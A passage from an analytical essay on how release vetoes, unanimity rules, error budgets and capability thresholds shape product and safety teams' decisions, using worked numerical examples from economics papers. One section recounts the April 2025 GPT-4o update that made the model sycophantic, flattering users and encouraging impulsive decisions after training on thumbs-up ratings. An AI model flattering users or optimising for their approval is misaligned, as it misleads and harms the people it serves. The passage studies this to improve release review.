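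In the running example, suppose the product team's private tests sort a hundred candidates into three groups: 70 with a 2% risk of harm, 20 with a 12% risk and 10 with a 62% risk. Overall, ten in a hundred are still harmful. The product team's risk threshold is 0.20, so it recommends the first two groups. Their average risk is 4.2%, just below the safety team's threshold of 0.05, so the safety team approves all 90. The safety team values this outcome at 14 per hundred candidates. If it could see the test results, it would approve only the first group, an outcome it values at 42.

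A slightly worse mix makes the recommendations useless. With 60 candidates at 2% risk, 30 at 12% and 10 at 52%, the product team recommends the first two groups, which have an average risk of 5.3%, and the safety team blocks them all. Both teams would gain if the product team could commit itself to recommending only the 60 safest, because the safety team would approve those. But once the safety team trusted its recommendations, the product team would be tempted to add the middle group. Test results that the safety team can check for itself would remove the problem.

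Larger harms have a similar effect. In the original mix, the safety team accepts the product team's recommendations only if the harm from a harmful release is less than about 23 times the gain from a harmless one. If it could identify the 70 safest candidates, it would accept them up to a ratio of 49. At ratios between 23 and 49, it therefore blocks 70 acceptable candidates because it can't tell which they are. The veto can lose a lot, but no more than the gains from the products it stops. If the ratio were 100, letting the product team decide would be worth −294 per hundred candidates to the safety team, compared with 0 for blocking everything.

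### Several reviewers with evidence of their own

The safety team may also run its own tests. Garfagnini and colleagues compared two ways of combining its evidence with the product team's: either both teams must vote for a release, or the product team makes a recommendation and the safety team decides. The safety team does better with the second, because the product team is more careful with its recommendation than with its vote. When both must vote for a release, the product team can rely on the safety team to stop the worst cases. But a recommendation affects the decision only when the safety team's own evidence is inconclusive, which is when a bad recommendation does the most damage. The second arrangement gives the safety team more than a veto, however, since it can also release a candidate the product team advised against.

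When several reviewers each hold a veto, they may not vote according to their own evidence, even if they all want the same thing. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for juries. A panel that must be unanimous to release a product resembles a jury that must be unanimous to convict, and releasing a harmful product corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant.

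Suppose three reviewers each run an independent test whose alarm sounds for 70% of harmful candidates and 10% of harmless ones. One candidate in ten is harmful. A reviewer whose alarm has sounded puts the risk at

(0.1 × 0.7)/(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.44.

On that evidence alone she would block. But her vote changes the outcome only if the other two approve, since otherwise the candidate is blocked anyway. She is pivotal only in that case, so she should ask how risky the candidate would be then. If the others vote on their own evidence, their approval means that neither of their alarms sounded. Each silent alarm has probability 0.3 for a harmful candidate and 0.9 for a harmless one, so the risk is

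(0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3²)/(0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9²) = 0.08.

If all three reviewers have the product team's threshold of 0.20, the alarmed reviewer should still approve. If they have the safety team's threshold of 0.05, she should block, but with a fourth reviewer the risk would fall to 0.03 and she should approve. This matches the earlier limits of two vetoes for the product team and three for the safety team. When there are more vetoes than a reviewer's own threshold justifies, she has a reason not to use hers.

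This is not yet an equilibrium for the reviewers with a threshold of 0.20. The other two can reason the same way and approve despite their own alarms, so their approval no longer shows that their alarms were silent. If they approved everything, she would learn nothing from their approval, the risk would go back to 0.44, and she should block.

In an equilibrium where all three behave alike, each approves without an alarm and approves with some probability s after one. A reviewer then approves a harmful candidate with probability 0.3 + 0.7s and a harmless one with probability 0.9 + 0.1s. The equilibrium value of s makes the risk exactly 0.20 for a reviewer with an alarm when the others approve, so that she is indifferent. In odds, with n reviewers, this means

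(7/9) × [(0.3 + 0.7s)/(0.9 + 0.1s)]ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/4.

The 7/9 is the odds of harm after one alarm, and 1/4 is a risk of 0.20 expressed as odds. With two reviewers no adjustment is necessary, because the risk after one alarm and one silent test is 0.206, just above the threshold. With more reviewers, the results are:

| Reviewers, all with a veto | Approve despite an alarm | Harmful released | Harmless released | Value per candidate (L = 4) |
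|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 9% | 81% | 0.693 |
| 3 | 33% | 15% | 81% | 0.671 |
| 10 | 81% | 23% | 82% | 0.647 |
| Limit as the number grows | 100% | 27% | 83% | 0.638 |

Adding veto holders therefore lets more harmful products through, the opposite of what happens when everyone votes on her own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that both kinds of mistake remain under unanimity however large the jury is, but disappear as the jury grows under rules that require a fixed share of votes short of unanimity. A panel of five that needs three approvals illustrates why. A member's vote changes the outcome only when the other four are split two against two, and then she should follow her own alarm. The arrangement is worth 0.827 per candidate.

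Three veto holders can also settle into different roles, where two follow their alarms and the third approves everything because she trusts the others to catch problems. Only two of the vetoes are then in use, and the value returns to 0.693. Nobody gains by changing her behaviour. All these results assume that the tests are independent. If the other reviewers relied on the same test that set off one reviewer's alarm, or missed the same faults, their approval would be weaker evidence, and 0.08 would be too low an estimate.

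### Talking before the vote

Real reviewers can tell each other about their alarms. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, argued that a non-binding vote before the real one removes the problem if the jurors' standards are close enough. In the example, three reviewers with a threshold of 0.20 would compare results and release a candidate with one alarm, where the risk is 0.08, but block one with two alarms, where it is 0.64. This raises the value from 0.671 to 0.788, even though each reviewer keeps her veto. A rule of two approvals out of three achieves the same value when each reviewer votes on her own evidence.

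Discussion works less well when thresholds differ. If a strict reviewer with a threshold of 0.05 replaces one of the three, she will block after a single alarm. A colleague who has the only alarm will want the release to go ahead and will know that mentioning the alarm would stop it. The colleague's report makes a difference only in that case, so the colleague has a reason to keep quiet. The strict reviewer would then have to treat silence with suspicion.

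Gerardi and Yariv (2007) proved more generally, in *Deliberative Voting*, that if people can talk before they vote, every rule short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. A rule that lets one person decide is different, because she can hold to her position whatever the others say. So discussion makes the exact number of approvals required less important, but does not make a veto equivalent to a majority vote.

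Experiments give the pivotal argument partial support. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, gave each member of a group a private clue that was right 70% of the time. The theory predicts that, under unanimity and without discussion, people whose clue pointed to innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. They did so 36% and 48% of the time. People voted against their own evidence more often in the larger groups, but the increase was much smaller than predicted, so adding members did not lead to more wrongful convictions, contrary to the theory.

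In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups of nine decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. The rules led to clearly different outcomes when members could not talk. Once they could, most people shared their clues honestly, the differences shrank and decisions improved under all three rules. This supports Coughlan's reply, but the participants were strangers with small sums at stake, and a product manager whose bonus depends on a launch has more to lose by mentioning an alarm.

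### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Release reviewers often have evidence that is harder to share than an alarm. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update passed review.

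Before launch, experienced staff spent time with the model to judge how it behaved. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were already studying related problems.

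The testers could advise but had no veto. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the favourable numbers, and it launched because users in the trial had responded well. In its account, OpenAI says that "we" made the decision and names no person or committee. The update reached all users on 25 April. By 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

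The favourable trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI also looks at those ratings in its user trials, so a model that had learned to please its users would probably do well in the trial whether or not it was good for them. The testers' impressions were vaguer but came from a different source, so they deserved more weight than the company gave them. However, we cannot tell from one launch how often such impressions are false alarms, and always following them might block many harmless updates.

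OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company had used its tests for hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) and deception mainly to track progress. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, and to explicitly approve the model's behaviour for each launch. It also promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when user trials look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates and comment before launch. The new rules give testers' impressions more weight, but OpenAI did not say that testers could block a launch.

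## Vetoes when the teams accept different levels of risk

Suppose the product team now hands over all its test results, so that both teams know the same facts. Of the hundred candidates, 70 have a 2% risk of harm, 20 a 12% risk and 10 a 62% risk, as before. The product team, with its threshold of 0.20, would release the first two groups, but the safety team, with its threshold of 0.05, would block the second and third.

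### The strictest team decides

If every team has a veto and all of them put the probability of harm at p, a release goes ahead only when p is below the lowest of the teams' thresholds. Adding a team can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged.

| Teams that must agree | Lowest threshold | Candidates released | Value to product team | Value to safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.20 | 90 | 71 | 14 |
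| Product and safety | 0.05 | 70 | 63 | 42 |
| Product, safety and legal | 0.05 | 70 | 63 | 42 |
| Product, safety, legal and public relations | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The legal team here counts a harmful release as a loss of 9, so its threshold is 0.10 and its veto changes nothing. The public relations team counts one as a loss of 99 and blocks everything, including 70 releases that the safety team considers well worth making. In Sah and Stiglitz's models, an extra reviewer could catch a fault that the others had missed, but when everyone has the same facts, an extra veto holder changes the outcome only if she is more cautious than the others.

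A firm that gives teams vetoes without checking how cautious they are should therefore expect each added veto to make it stricter. If each team's threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.20, the lowest of n thresholds averages 0.20/(n + 1), which is 0.10 for one team, 0.05 for three and 0.02 for nine. Requiring fewer approvals weakens the effect. If two approvals out of three were enough, the middle threshold would decide.

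Different teams may also be strictest about different kinds of harm. If the legal team is strictest about privacy and the safety team about physical injury, the company will be as strict as the legal team on privacy and as strict as the safety team on injury, and so stricter overall than either team.

### The firm's attitude to risk

Strategy researchers often treat a firm as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. In *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, Csaszar and Eklund (2026) worked out what those preferences would have to be, given the members' own preferences and the rule that combines their votes.

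They start from each member's utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the member likes it. People judge imperfectly, so a member with utility u for a project approves it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). For unanimity, Csaszar and Eklund multiply the members' probabilities, as for review in series, and ask what utility a single person would need in order to approve equally often. For members A and B, the answer is

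−ln(e^(−u_A) + e^(−u_B) + e^(−u_A − u_B)).

If both members must approve a project, the firm's utility is close to the lowest of three numbers: A's utility, B's utility and the sum of the two. When both members dislike the project, the sum is the lowest, and the firm's utility is close to it because either member may block the project. If one approval is enough, the firm's utility is close to the highest of the three.

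In one example, member A's utility from a result x is 5 + x and member B's is −5 + 3x. A bet pays +10 or −10 with equal probability. Both utility functions are straight lines, so each member would consider the bet as good as a certain result of 0. The pair treats the bet as equivalent to a certain loss of 2.5 if both must approve, and to a certain gain of 4.4 if one approval is enough. The voting rule therefore determines whether the pair is cautious or bold, even though each member is neutral towards risk.

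Csaszar and Eklund also calculate that the pair needs a 73% chance of winning to accept the bet under unanimity, and 11% if one approval is enough. Alone, A would need 25% and B 58%, so the pair under unanimity is stricter than its stricter member. The apparent conflict with the lowest-threshold result arises because Csaszar and Eklund combine the members' views of each certain outcome before averaging over the bet. If A and B each weighed up the whole bet and then voted under unanimity, they would usually accept it once the chance of winning passed about 58%. A release committee votes on the whole bet, so 58% is the better guide for it.

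When members judge imperfectly, larger groups are still harsher under unanimity. By the same method, three identical members who each value a project at −3 act like one person who values it at −9.1, and if each values it at +3, they act like one person who values it at +1.9. Csaszar and Eklund assume that members' errors are independent, and they leave a laboratory test of the theory to future work.

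They also apply the theory to two competing firms that choose how much to produce. Both would earn more if both required unanimity, because they would produce less, but competition could lead them to adopt bolder decision rules that raise output and lower profits.

In their last case, members want opposite things. One faction of an academic department likes theorists and another likes empirical researchers. If hiring requires unanimity, only candidates near the middle have much chance, and even the most acceptable one is approved only about 20% of the time. A department can only choose among the candidates who apply, whereas a product team can redesign its proposal to get past a veto.

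### When the proposer can adjust the scope

A company can release a product to only some customers, or leave out its riskiest features. Let the scope of a release run from 0, the status quo, where nothing goes out, to 10, where every customer gets every feature. The safety team's ideal is 2 and the product team's is 10, and each team prefers results closer to its ideal.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this kind of choice for public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and voters either accept it or fall back on a status quo that the law specifies. The official wants the largest budget that can pass and, in the model, knows what the voters want. Because nobody else can propose an alternative, the voters cannot hold out for the budget they like best.

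The safety team is in the same position as those voters. Scopes of 0 and 4 are both 2 points from its ideal, so it is indifferent between them. The product team therefore offers 4, and the safety team accepts. Despite its veto over every release, the safety team is no better off than if nothing had been released.

A different status quo changes the result:

| If the safety team blocks | The product team offers | Distance from the safety team's ideal |
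|---|---|---|
| Scope stays at 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Scope stays at 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Scope stays at 2 | No change | 0 |
| Scope stays at 3 | No change | 1 |
| Scope stays at 0, with a security hole as bad as a scope of 7 | 7 | 5 |

A worse status quo strengthens the proposer. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without their approval, a result they called seemingly perverse. Similarly, the safety team would gain by letting the product team release up to a scope of 2 without review, because the product team could no longer threaten it with no release at all. A product team that wants a wide release, however, benefits if the old version is poorly maintained.

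Romer and Rosenthal suggested Oregon as a possible test. School boards there needed voters' approval for budgets above a legal limit. The limit was based on each district's 1916 spending plus 6% a year, so it varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to current officials.

A stricter veto holder can help the safety team here by limiting what the product team can offer. Suppose the legal team's ideal is 1. It will accept nothing above 2, so the product team has to offer 2, which is what the safety team wants. If the legal team's ideal were 0.5, though, the offer would be 1, and if it were 0, there would be no release.

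### Offering a menu

The product team could offer exactly 4 only because it knew the safety team's ideal. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) studied a proposer who is unsure what the veto holder wants. Such a proposer may do better to offer several options and let the veto holder choose.

Suppose the safety team's ideal is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and only the safety team knows which. It always accepts an offer of 4. It accepts an offer of 10 only if its ideal is 6, so the average scope is 5. Suppose the product team instead offers a choice between 3 and 9. A safety team with an ideal of 2 picks 3. One with an ideal of 6 is equally far from both, and if it picks 9, the average scope is 6. Compared with the offer of 10, this choice is better for the product team and leaves the safety team closer to its ideal in both cases.

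The best menu for the product team depends on which ideals the safety team is likely to have. Suppose the menu allows every scope from 0 to 10, and the product team removes everything between 4 and 6. A safety team whose ideal is between 4 and 5 now chooses 4, and one whose ideal is between 5 and 6 chooses 6. If lower ideals are more likely than higher ones throughout the range, the product team loses more than it gains from each such removal. Kartik and colleagues proved that the full range is then the best menu, so the safety team gets its ideal even though it formally has only a veto. If higher ideals are more likely and the product team gains equally from each extra point of scope, the product team should offer only 10 and accept the risk of a veto. In many cases between these two, the best menu runs from some minimum scope up to 10.

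A proposer who dislikes risk offers a longer menu, as insurance against a veto. A proposer who expects the veto holder to share its aims offers a shorter one. The shorter menu reverses the usual advice to give more freedom to people who share one's aims, because here the proposer offers choice only to avoid a veto and has nothing to learn from the other side's expertise. This behaviour also gives a safety team a reason to keep its preferences private, since the outcome was 4 when the product team knew that the safety team's ideal was 2.

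A menu works best when the product team cannot make another offer, but in most firms it can. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) models a proposer who can make a new offer after each rejection. The veto holder then has a reason to reject acceptable offers in the hope of better ones. In some equilibria, the proposer starts with a high offer and concedes so quickly that the veto holder gets roughly her ideal outcome, unless that ideal is extreme.

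The proposer can also "leapfrog", as Ali and colleagues call it, by making the modest offer first. In the example, the product team first offers about 2. A safety team with an ideal of 2 accepts at once. If the safety team refuses, the product team concludes that the safety team's ideal is 6 and from then on offers only 10. The safety team accepts, because 10 is closer to 6 than 0 is. If delay does little harm, the average scope is again about 6. The general model of Ali and colleagues can have equilibria that favour either side.

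### Different values or different beliefs

So far, the teams have disagreed only about how bad harm would be. A safety team might also block a release because it thinks harm is more likely than the other teams do. Van den Steen's *Authority versus Persuasion* (2008) studies open disagreement, in which people know they hold different beliefs and have no private information that would explain the difference. Neither side changes its mind on hearing the other's view, because neither thinks the other has evidence it lacks.

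The two sources of disagreement can lead to identical decisions. If a harmless release brings a gain of 1, the threshold rule is equivalent to releasing when the odds of harm times L are below 1. When p is 0.10, the odds are 1/9, so a safety team with L = 19 calculates 2.11 and blocks the release. A team with L = 4 also gets 2.11 if it thinks the odds are 4.75 times as high, a probability of 0.35.

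Even a complete list of test results and decisions would not distinguish the pessimistic team from the team that gives harm 4.75 times the weight. If everyone agrees on how reliable a test is, Bayes' rule multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so the pessimistic team's odds remain 4.75 times as high after every result. The two teams therefore block exactly the same candidates.

To help tell whether teams disagree about how likely harm is or about how much it matters, a company could ask each team for a probability of harm before every release and later compare the forecasts with what happened. If only one candidate in ten proves harmful, a team that expected one in three should revise its beliefs, while a team with L = 19 has nothing to revise. However, candidates that the safety team blocks never produce an outcome. A team that cares a great deal about harm may also overstate its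 forecast, because a high probability of harm is a more persuasive argument than the team's own aversion to it.

What a team expects from new evidence can also help show whether it holds a different belief about the risk or only accepts a different level of it. Che and Kartik (2009) observed in *Opinions as Incentives* that an adviser who differs from a decision-maker in belief expects evidence to move the decision-maker towards the adviser's view, whereas one who differs only in preferences does not. The earlier test, whose alarm sounds for 70% of harmful candidates and 10% of harmless ones, would move the product team's estimate of the probability of harm from 0.10 to 0.44 if the alarm sounded and to 0.04 if it did not. A safety team that also believes 0.10 expects the product team's estimate to stay at 0.10 on average. A safety team that believes 0.35 expects alarms to be more likely,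 so it expects the product team's estimate to rise to 0.16 on average. Wanting a test is weaker evidence of a different belief, because a team that merely cares more about harm could also welcome a test that might stop the release.

Evidence can also hurt the person who asks for it. In Van den Steen's model, a manager who disagrees with an employee can give an order, gather evidence to persuade him, or do both. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that a fast design is right and his manager orders a cautious one. If the right design adds 0.5 to the project's chance of success and success is worth 10 to him, he thinks obeying would lose him 0.5 × 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3. If disobeying would lose him 3.5, he obeys. To persuade him, the manager then runs a test that is right 70% of the time, and it favours the fast design. The engineer is now 90% sure and thinks obeying would lose him 4, so he disobeys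 an order he would have obeyed without the test.

Van den Steen (2010) argued in *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control* that people value control more when they disagree more, because they think their own decisions are better. Teams may therefore compete hardest for veto rights over new technology, where there is little experience to settle who is right. He also concluded that, under such disagreement, one party should hold all the income and control of a project. This conflicts with Fama and Jensen's argument for separating proposal from approval, which is based on conflicting incentives rather than sincere disagreement.

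### Agreeing on a limit in advance

Teams can agree beforehand on how much harm is acceptable, so that they don't repeat the same argument over every release candidate. Google does this for its online services. Its developers want to release new features quickly, while its site reliability engineers, who keep the services running, know that changes cause outages. The two groups share a reliability target and treat the permitted shortfall as an error budget.

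A target of 99.9% availability gives a service a downtime budget of 0.1%, or 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month. Suppose a faulty release takes the service down for 12 minutes on day 4, and a hardware failure takes it down for 9 minutes on day 11. That leaves 22.2 minutes, and releases continue. On day 19, another release causes a 25-minute outage, which brings the total to 46 minutes and exceeds the budget.

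Under a model policy that Google has published, the team then halts all changes except urgent fixes and security fixes until the service is back within its target. If the company counts only the latest 30 days, the first outage drops out of the count on day 34, the total falls to 34 minutes, and ordinary releases can resume. The exception for fixes matters because a complete freeze would leave the service unchanged even when its current state was causing the problem.

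An error budget acts as a veto that takes effect when downtime passes a set limit. Nobody has to persuade a cautious colleague that the next release is safe, and a product team that uses up the budget delays its own later releases. The teams still differ in how much risk they accept, but they settle the disagreement when they choose the availability target. A 99.99% target would allow 4.3 minutes of downtime, so the outage on day 4 would have stopped releases. A 99% target would allow 432 minutes, and all three outages together would have used about a tenth of that.

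The teams can also end up disputing how to measure an outage. If only half of users' requests failed during the outage on day 19, a company that counts failed requests could record it as 12.5 minutes instead of 25, and releases would continue. A known limit has another drawback for the stricter team, similar to the one in Romer and Rosenthal's model, because the product team knows exactly how far it can go and may use the whole budget.

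AI developers have adopted another kind of limit, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which a model could make a particular disaster possible. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) lists the main dangers that these limits address as help with biological weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and self-replication without human oversight. An error budget counts harm that has already happened, while a capability threshold depends on tests of what a model could do. A service also recovers its error budget as old outages drop out of the count, but a model that can help design a weapon does not lose that ability after a month without incidents.

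A developer may still release a model that crosses a capability threshold after adding safeguards, and it can set an earlier warning level to give itself time. In an opinion piece favouring stronger limits, Newman and colleagues argue that response plans should include refusing to release.

### Harms too rare to count

A limit on rare, severe harm is hard to enforce like an error budget, because it takes too long to find out whether releases are within it. Google can see within weeks whether a service is meeting its target. Suppose instead that a company accepts a catastrophe in no more than one in 1,000 releases. It would need 2,995 releases in a row without a catastrophe before it could claim with 95% confidence that the rate was below that limit, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is about 0.05. At one release a week, that would take almost 58 years, during which the product would change completely. Freezing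 releases after a catastrophe also would not undo the harm.

One reply is to count warning signs instead, such as near misses or dangerous abilities that appear in tests. These are more common than catastrophes, and a company can look for them before release. Capability thresholds rely on these signs, which make a limit usable. But someone still has to judge how often a warning sign leads to real harm, and two teams that openly disagree will differ about that too. A clean test result also gives little reassurance about dangers nobody thought to test for.

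Newman and colleagues recommend margins of safety to allow for uncertainty. If a company wants to block anything with a risk above 0.05 and its estimates may be too low by a factor of two, it should block anything with an estimated risk above 0.025. It will then also block some candidates whose true risk is acceptable. To choose the margin, the teams must again decide how many false blocks they would accept to avoid one false release, but they can at least do this before anyone has a launch date to defend.

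A limit can also be useful without a precise count. If the company has written down that a certain test result rules out a release, the product team has to argue for changing the rule, which is harder to do quietly than arguing that one candidate is an exception. This protection is weak if the people who want the release also set the limit and decide whether the product has crossed it. Newman and colleagues criticise AI companies for this, noting that regulators do not let food and drug makers be the only judges of their products' safety. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds and check compliance. Outsiders have less to gain from a launch, but they would depend on the developer for much of the evidence, as the safety team depends on the product team.

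## How a veto changes effort, candour and who takes the job

In the analysis so far, an extra veto changes which candidates the company releases but not which ones the product team builds. In practice, a team that expects a review takes it into account when deciding how hard to work, what to work on and how much to tell the reviewer. The veto also affects how hard the safety team looks for faults, and perhaps who leads that team.

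### Effort when a superior may overrule

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate each search for a good project. The boss finds her favourite with probability E and the subordinate finds his with probability e, and a higher probability takes more effort. Her favourite is worth B to her and his is worth b to him. Their interests partly coincide, so his favourite is worth αB to her on average and hers is worth βb to him. If the boss has formal authority, she carries out her own favourite when she finds it and otherwise approves his. Their expected payoffs are

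boss: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e),

where g_P and g_A are the costs of effort. Each of them adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

(1 − αe)B = g_P′(E) and (1 − E)b = g_A′(e).

The main result, in the second equation, is that the subordinate works less the more the boss looks into his field. His work matters only when she has found nothing, because otherwise she picks her own project whatever he has done.

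Suppose the boss's favourite project is worth B = 1 to her and the subordinate's is worth b = 0.8 to him, with effort costs of 0.7E² for her and e²/2 for him. In 75% of cases they want the same project, and in the rest each one's favourite is worth nothing to the other, so α and β are 0.75. If the boss keeps the final decision, she searches with E = 0.5, he searches with e = 0.4, and her payoff is 0.475. If she hands the decision over to him permanently, he searches harder (0.65), she searches less (0.25), and her payoff rises to 0.531. Her payoff would be higher still, at 0.6, if she were too busy to search at all, because he would then search with e = 0.8. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-designed firm gives a boss somewhat more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, because being overloaded makes her promise not to interfere believable.

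A veto holder has less power than a boss with full authority, because she cannot substitute a project of her own. If she studied half of the subordinate's proposals and blocked a quarter of those because she disliked them, a project he had found would still go ahead with probability 0.875. His effort would be 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, compared with 0.8 without supervision and 0.4 under the boss.

Superiors can also limit a veto's damage to initiative by using it sparingly. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior with many subordinates may build a reputation for overruling them only when a project would harm her. She can also let a subordinate start without approval and keep a costly right to stop him later, which leaves him with more initiative than requiring prior approval does.

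Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, studied these incentives in a laboratory game where people could keep authority or delegate it. Many kept it even when they would have earned more by delegating. Those in control put in more effort than was profitable. The model predicts that subordinates will work less because their work pays less, but a large share of subordinates in the game cut their effort further than their financial interest justified. However, the experiment concerned authority over the whole decision, so a veto alone may discourage people less.

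### When a veto improves the product

Closer supervision does not always reduce effort. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring for offences such as embezzlement, which both sides know in advance to be wrong. In that case, more checking makes people behave better. A release review can both discourage effort and improve behaviour. The product team's reward for building a candidate at all depends on the overall chance of approval, and its reward for making the candidate harmless depends on how much more often harmless candidates pass than harmful ones.

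With reviewers who each pass 90% of harmless candidates and 30% of harmful ones, and one candidate in ten harmful, these are:

| | Chance of approval | Extra chance if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| No veto | 100% | 0 points |
| One reviewer | 84% | 60 points |
| Two in series | 74% | 72 points |
| Ten in series | 31% | 35 points |
| Four approvals out of five | 83% | 89 points |
| Safety team blocks everything | 0% | 0 points |

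A second veto gives the product team less reason to build candidates but more reason to make them harmless. With ten vetoes, both incentives are weaker than with one veto. The incentive for quality may explain part of the fall in defaults at the bank Berg studied.

The reviewer's own aims also affect how hard the proposer works. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) models a politician who works on a reform, an expert authority that reports on its quality, and a legislature that decides whether to pass it. An authority that favours the reform sometimes reports that a bad one is good, so the politician works less. An authority that opposes it sometimes reports that a good one is bad, so the politician works harder to compensate. The reform can pass more often under the opposing authority. This happens when the status quo is poor, which makes the legislature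 easy to persuade, and when extra effort does not quickly become harder.

Two features of the model limit what it implies for a safety team. First, the politician chooses her effort before she sees how strict the authority will be. If she saw the authority's standard first, a friendly authority would produce the most approvals, because it could commit itself to any standard, including a hostile authority's. Second, the authority only reports and has no veto. If it had a veto and opposed every reform, it would block them all and nobody would have a reason to work on them.

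### Reasons to look for faults

The safety team has to put in effort too, and a company often can't see how hard the team has looked for problems. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues for giving opposed causes to separate people, as courts do with prosecution and defence. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the argument in a simple model.

Suppose a company has a new version on limited trial and can launch it fully, withdraw it or continue the trial. One search may find evidence of a large benefit, and another evidence of a serious fault. Each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. The company launches the version if there is evidence only of the benefit, withdraws it if there is evidence only of the fault, and continues the trial if there is evidence of both or neither. The company can base pay on the decision but not on the evidence.

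With two advocates, the one looking for benefits gets paid only after a launch, which requires her to succeed and her opponent to fail. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so a payment of 1/0.21, or about 4.8, covers her effort. The same holds for her opponent, so the company pays 2 units on average for two searches.

One person doing both jobs has a weaker incentive, because if she finds evidence of both a benefit and a fault, the two cancel out and the company continues the trial, as it would if she had done nothing. If she gets paid for a launch or a withdrawal, she earns the payment with probability 0.30 after one search and 0.42 after two. Because the second search adds only 0.12, the payment has to be 8.3 to make her do both, and the company pays 3.5 on average. If each search succeeded at least half the time, the second would not raise her chance of payment, and no payment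 based on the decision would make her do both. *Partisan Advocates*, a later theoretical paper, also finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, even when pay can depend on the information they provide.

This supports having a team whose job is to find faults, but not necessarily giving that team a veto. In the model, someone else makes the decision, and agents can neither forge nor hide evidence. If a safety team got a bonus for every block and could block without evidence, it could easily earn the bonus without finding any faults.

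Beniers and colleagues also give a reason to search for a project's benefits before its faults. If the company knows that the first search found a benefit, it can pay the second advocate for preventing a launch. If both advocates search at the same time over two periods, one whose opponent succeeds early may give up unless the company also pays for keeping the status quo, which rewards people who have found nothing. Searching in sequence takes longer or leaves less time for each search. They add that, for a simple yes-or-no decision, a decision-maker who leans towards the status quo saves effort by asking about faults only after somebody has shown that the project has benefits.

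### Advisers and colleagues who disagree

Advisers can have reasons besides pay to look for evidence. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser works harder to find evidence when he expects it to persuade the decision-maker to share his belief.

Suppose the chief executive must choose how many weeks to test a release candidate. She expects the right number to be 8, and a safety adviser expects 10. Each one's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 weeks, and both measure the loss as the square of the error. The adviser can run a study that gives the right number plus an error, also with a standard deviation of 2 weeks. After seeing the result, each would choose the number halfway between it and their earlier estimate.

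If everyone sees the result, the adviser values the study at

(variance removed) + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ² = 2 + 4 − 1 = 5,

where μ is the initial disagreement and ρ is the weight that the study gets, here one half. Without the study, he thinks the chief executive will choose 2 weeks too few. With it, he expects her to be only 1 week short on average. An adviser who also expected 8 weeks would value the study at 2, because he would have nobody to persuade.

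If only the adviser sees the study's result, he may hide it. Suppose the result points to 6 weeks, so the chief executive would choose 7 and the adviser would want 8. If he says he found nothing, and she expects him to find something half the time, she chooses about 7.7. He prefers that to 7, so he keeps quiet. He hides any result between roughly 3.4 and 7.4 weeks but reveals a lower one, because 7.7 would then be too long even for him. She would choose 8 if she did not suspect him of hiding results. Her suspicion also makes evidence more valuable to him, at 6.3 or more, because he loses by coming back with nothing.

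Che and Kartik proved that the decision-maker does better with an adviser who disagrees at least slightly than with one who fully agrees. A small disagreement causes very little hiding and a larger gain in effort. This result does not fully carry over to advisers whose values differ. An adviser who agrees that the right number is probably 8 weeks, but wants 2 more for safety, values the public study at only 2 because he does not expect it to favour longer testing. If he instead expects the right number to be 10, and still wants 2 extra weeks, he values the study at 9, but if he expects 6, he values it at 1. So a safety lead who cares a great deal about harm may do little research if she doubts that it will reveal any.

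In this model, giving the adviser the decision can make him work less, because he no longer has to persuade anyone. Aghion and Tirole reach the opposite result because their subordinate searches for projects he wants to carry out, and authority protects his work from being wasted. A safety team is closer to the adviser. It could block a release based on what it already believes if it had the final word, but it needs evidence that would convince the chief executive if she can override it.

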